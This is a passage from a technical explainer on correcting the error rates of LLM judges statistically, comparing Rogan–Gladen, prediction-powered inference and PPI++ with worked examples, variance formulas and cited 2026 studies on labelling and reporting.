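Now suppose the developer measured the error rates with balanced set A and later switched to the accept-heavy demonstrations. The formula gives (0.860 + 0.540 − 1) / 0.1685, or 237%, which is impossible. A judge with set A's error rates would be expected to accept at most 62.8% of answers even if all were good, so an acceptance rate of 86% shows that the error rates are out of date.

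A smaller change can go unnoticed. The reject-heavy demonstrations produced an acceptance rate of 58%, only 2.5 points above set A's. Correcting that 58% with set A's error rates gives 71%, which looks plausible but is almost 15 points too high. The developer has to measure the error rates again whenever the demonstrations change.

Even with the same prompt, error rates measured on one dataset can give a wrong correction on another. Given the accept-heavy demonstrations, the judge accepted 83% of MSVD-QA answers, while people accepted 63.5%. Correcting the 83% with the error rates from NExT-QA gives 40%.

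### Why weak judges give imprecise corrections

The formula divides by J, so a small J magnifies every error in the other numbers. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + θ² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / J²

Here se and sp are the sensitivity and specificity, n is the number of answers without human labels, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labelled answers that people accepted and rejected.

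With set A's error rates, 113 accepted and 87 rejected answers, and unlimited unlabelled answers, the corrected 95% interval is about ±40 points. Using only the 200 human labels gives ±7 points. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.9, the corrected interval would be ±5 points, and the judge would be worth using.

Lee and colleagues work out when this correction beats using the same number of human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 0.85, which means a J of 0.71. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot responses, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

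### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the same data but does not divide by J. It subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled answers from its acceptance rate on the unlabelled ones. Suppose the accept-heavy judge accepts 84% of 5,000 new answers. On the 200 labelled answers, its acceptance rate was 29.5 points too high, so the estimate is 54.5%.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge's verdicts count. It starts from the human acceptance rate on the labelled answers, h, and adds a fraction of the change in the judge's rate:

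estimate = h + λ (p_new − p_labelled)

If λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. If λ is 1, it is ordinary prediction-powered inference. PPI++ chooses the λ that minimises the variance. The Rogan–Gladen correction also fits this form, with λ equal to 1/J. In this example, the four methods give:

| Method | λ | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0 | 56.5% | ±6.9 points |
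| PPI++ | 0.35 | 55.8% | ±6.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | 54.5% | ±7.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.6 | 45.4% | ±30 points |

This judge is so weak that ordinary prediction-powered inference does worse than the human labels alone, and PPI++ helps only as much as about 13 extra human labels would. If the judge had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, PPI++ would make the 200 human labels as useful as more than 500.

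Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for Yes-or-No verdicts in large samples, no method of this general kind is more precise than PPI++ with the best λ. They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the human preferences as labels. The 90% intervals were 27–30 points wide for PPI++ and 76–96 for Rogan–Gladen. In several cases, intervals based on the raw verdicts never contained the true figure. But with 41 to 49 labels, the standard formula for the human labels alone gives intervals 24–26 points wide, so the judges added little or nothing.

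A developer can check in advance whether a judge is likely to help. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a rule of thumb based on ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's scores and human scores. By this rule, a judge is worthwhile if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if ρ² is below 0.2. The video judge's ρ² on NExT-QA was at most 0.13 with each of the four sets of demonstrations.

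### Choosing which answers to label

Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled answers to be a random sample of the ones the developer wants to assess. The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't, as long as the judge's error rates are the same on both sets. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If 75% of the labelled answers are acceptable but only 50% of the new ones are, prediction-powered inference will give an estimate of about 60% for the new answers, while Rogan–Gladen will still give 50% on average. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason.

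However, the judge's error rates often depend on which model wrote the answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, using Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's.

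PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead. It was the least bad method, but it overestimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval narrowly excluded the true value. For most developers, the best approach is to label a random sample of each model's answers and use PPI++. Rogan–Gladen makes sense when a random sample is impossible and there is evidence that the error rates are stable.

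### Reporting the results

Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J with confidence intervals, and stating whether the same error rates were used for every model. If J is low, researchers should make a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.

Significance tests on a judge's raw verdicts can give false positives even when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo found that for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false positive is highest when agreement is almost perfect. This is probably because there is then little random noise to hide a small but consistent bias. If a judge favours one system by two points, a comparison of thousands of answers can make that bias look like a real difference between the systems. Arawjo provides corrected versions of nine common tests, all of which require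 at least 15 human labels.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends prediction-powered inference to search rankings. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends it to rankings of models when earlier results determine which pairs people compare next.

All of these methods correct totals and averages, but someone whose claim the judge has rejected needs that particular verdict to be right. The panel test by Omar and colleagues comes closer to meeting that need, because it checks whether the judge can replace a human annotator. About 100 items are often enough, but each needs at least three human labels. When the researchers chose the best of five prompting methods for each judge and dataset, the pass rate rose from 35.3% to 47.3%. Part of that increase may be luck, since five attempts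 give a judge more chances to pass, so a developer should confirm the chosen prompt on new items.

### Remedies that require a Bayesian judge

None of the remedies above requires the judge to be Bayesian. Averaging over orders requires only that order is irrelevant to the task, and the statistical corrections depend on stable error rates or random sampling.

Correcting for label balance by formula could bias a judge. Lopsided demonstrations would shift a flat-prior judge's log-odds by 0.69, and a developer could reverse that shift. But the video judge's acceptance rate did not fall with reject-heavy demonstrations, so adding 0.69 to its log-odds would probably make it too lenient if it was already reasonably calibrated.

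Estimating a judge's uncertainty from its own continuations also depends on the judge behaving like a Bayesian. If a Bayesian judge's probability of Yes for the kite answer varied widely across its invented continuations, that would mean the demonstrations had left the standard unclear.

The spread can be meaningless if the judge is not Bayesian. The learner that counts every head twice will eventually generate almost nothing but heads, so it will appear certain about the coin after only four observed flips. The learner that moves its forecast a tenth of the way toward each flip passes the martingale test, but each of its continuations eventually settles into all heads or all tails, so it would appear certain that the coin always lands on the same side. Since language models often fail the martingale test and discount older evidence, a developer should check this method against human labels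 before relying on it.

A simpler check uses real examples. The developer can draw ten sets of demonstrations from a pool of human-labelled items and run the judge on the kite answer with each set. If the probability of Yes ranges from 0.2 to 0.9, the verdict depends heavily on the choice of demonstrations, and a larger set may help. If the probability stays near 0.5, more examples of the same kind probably won't make the verdict clearer, and a person should decide.
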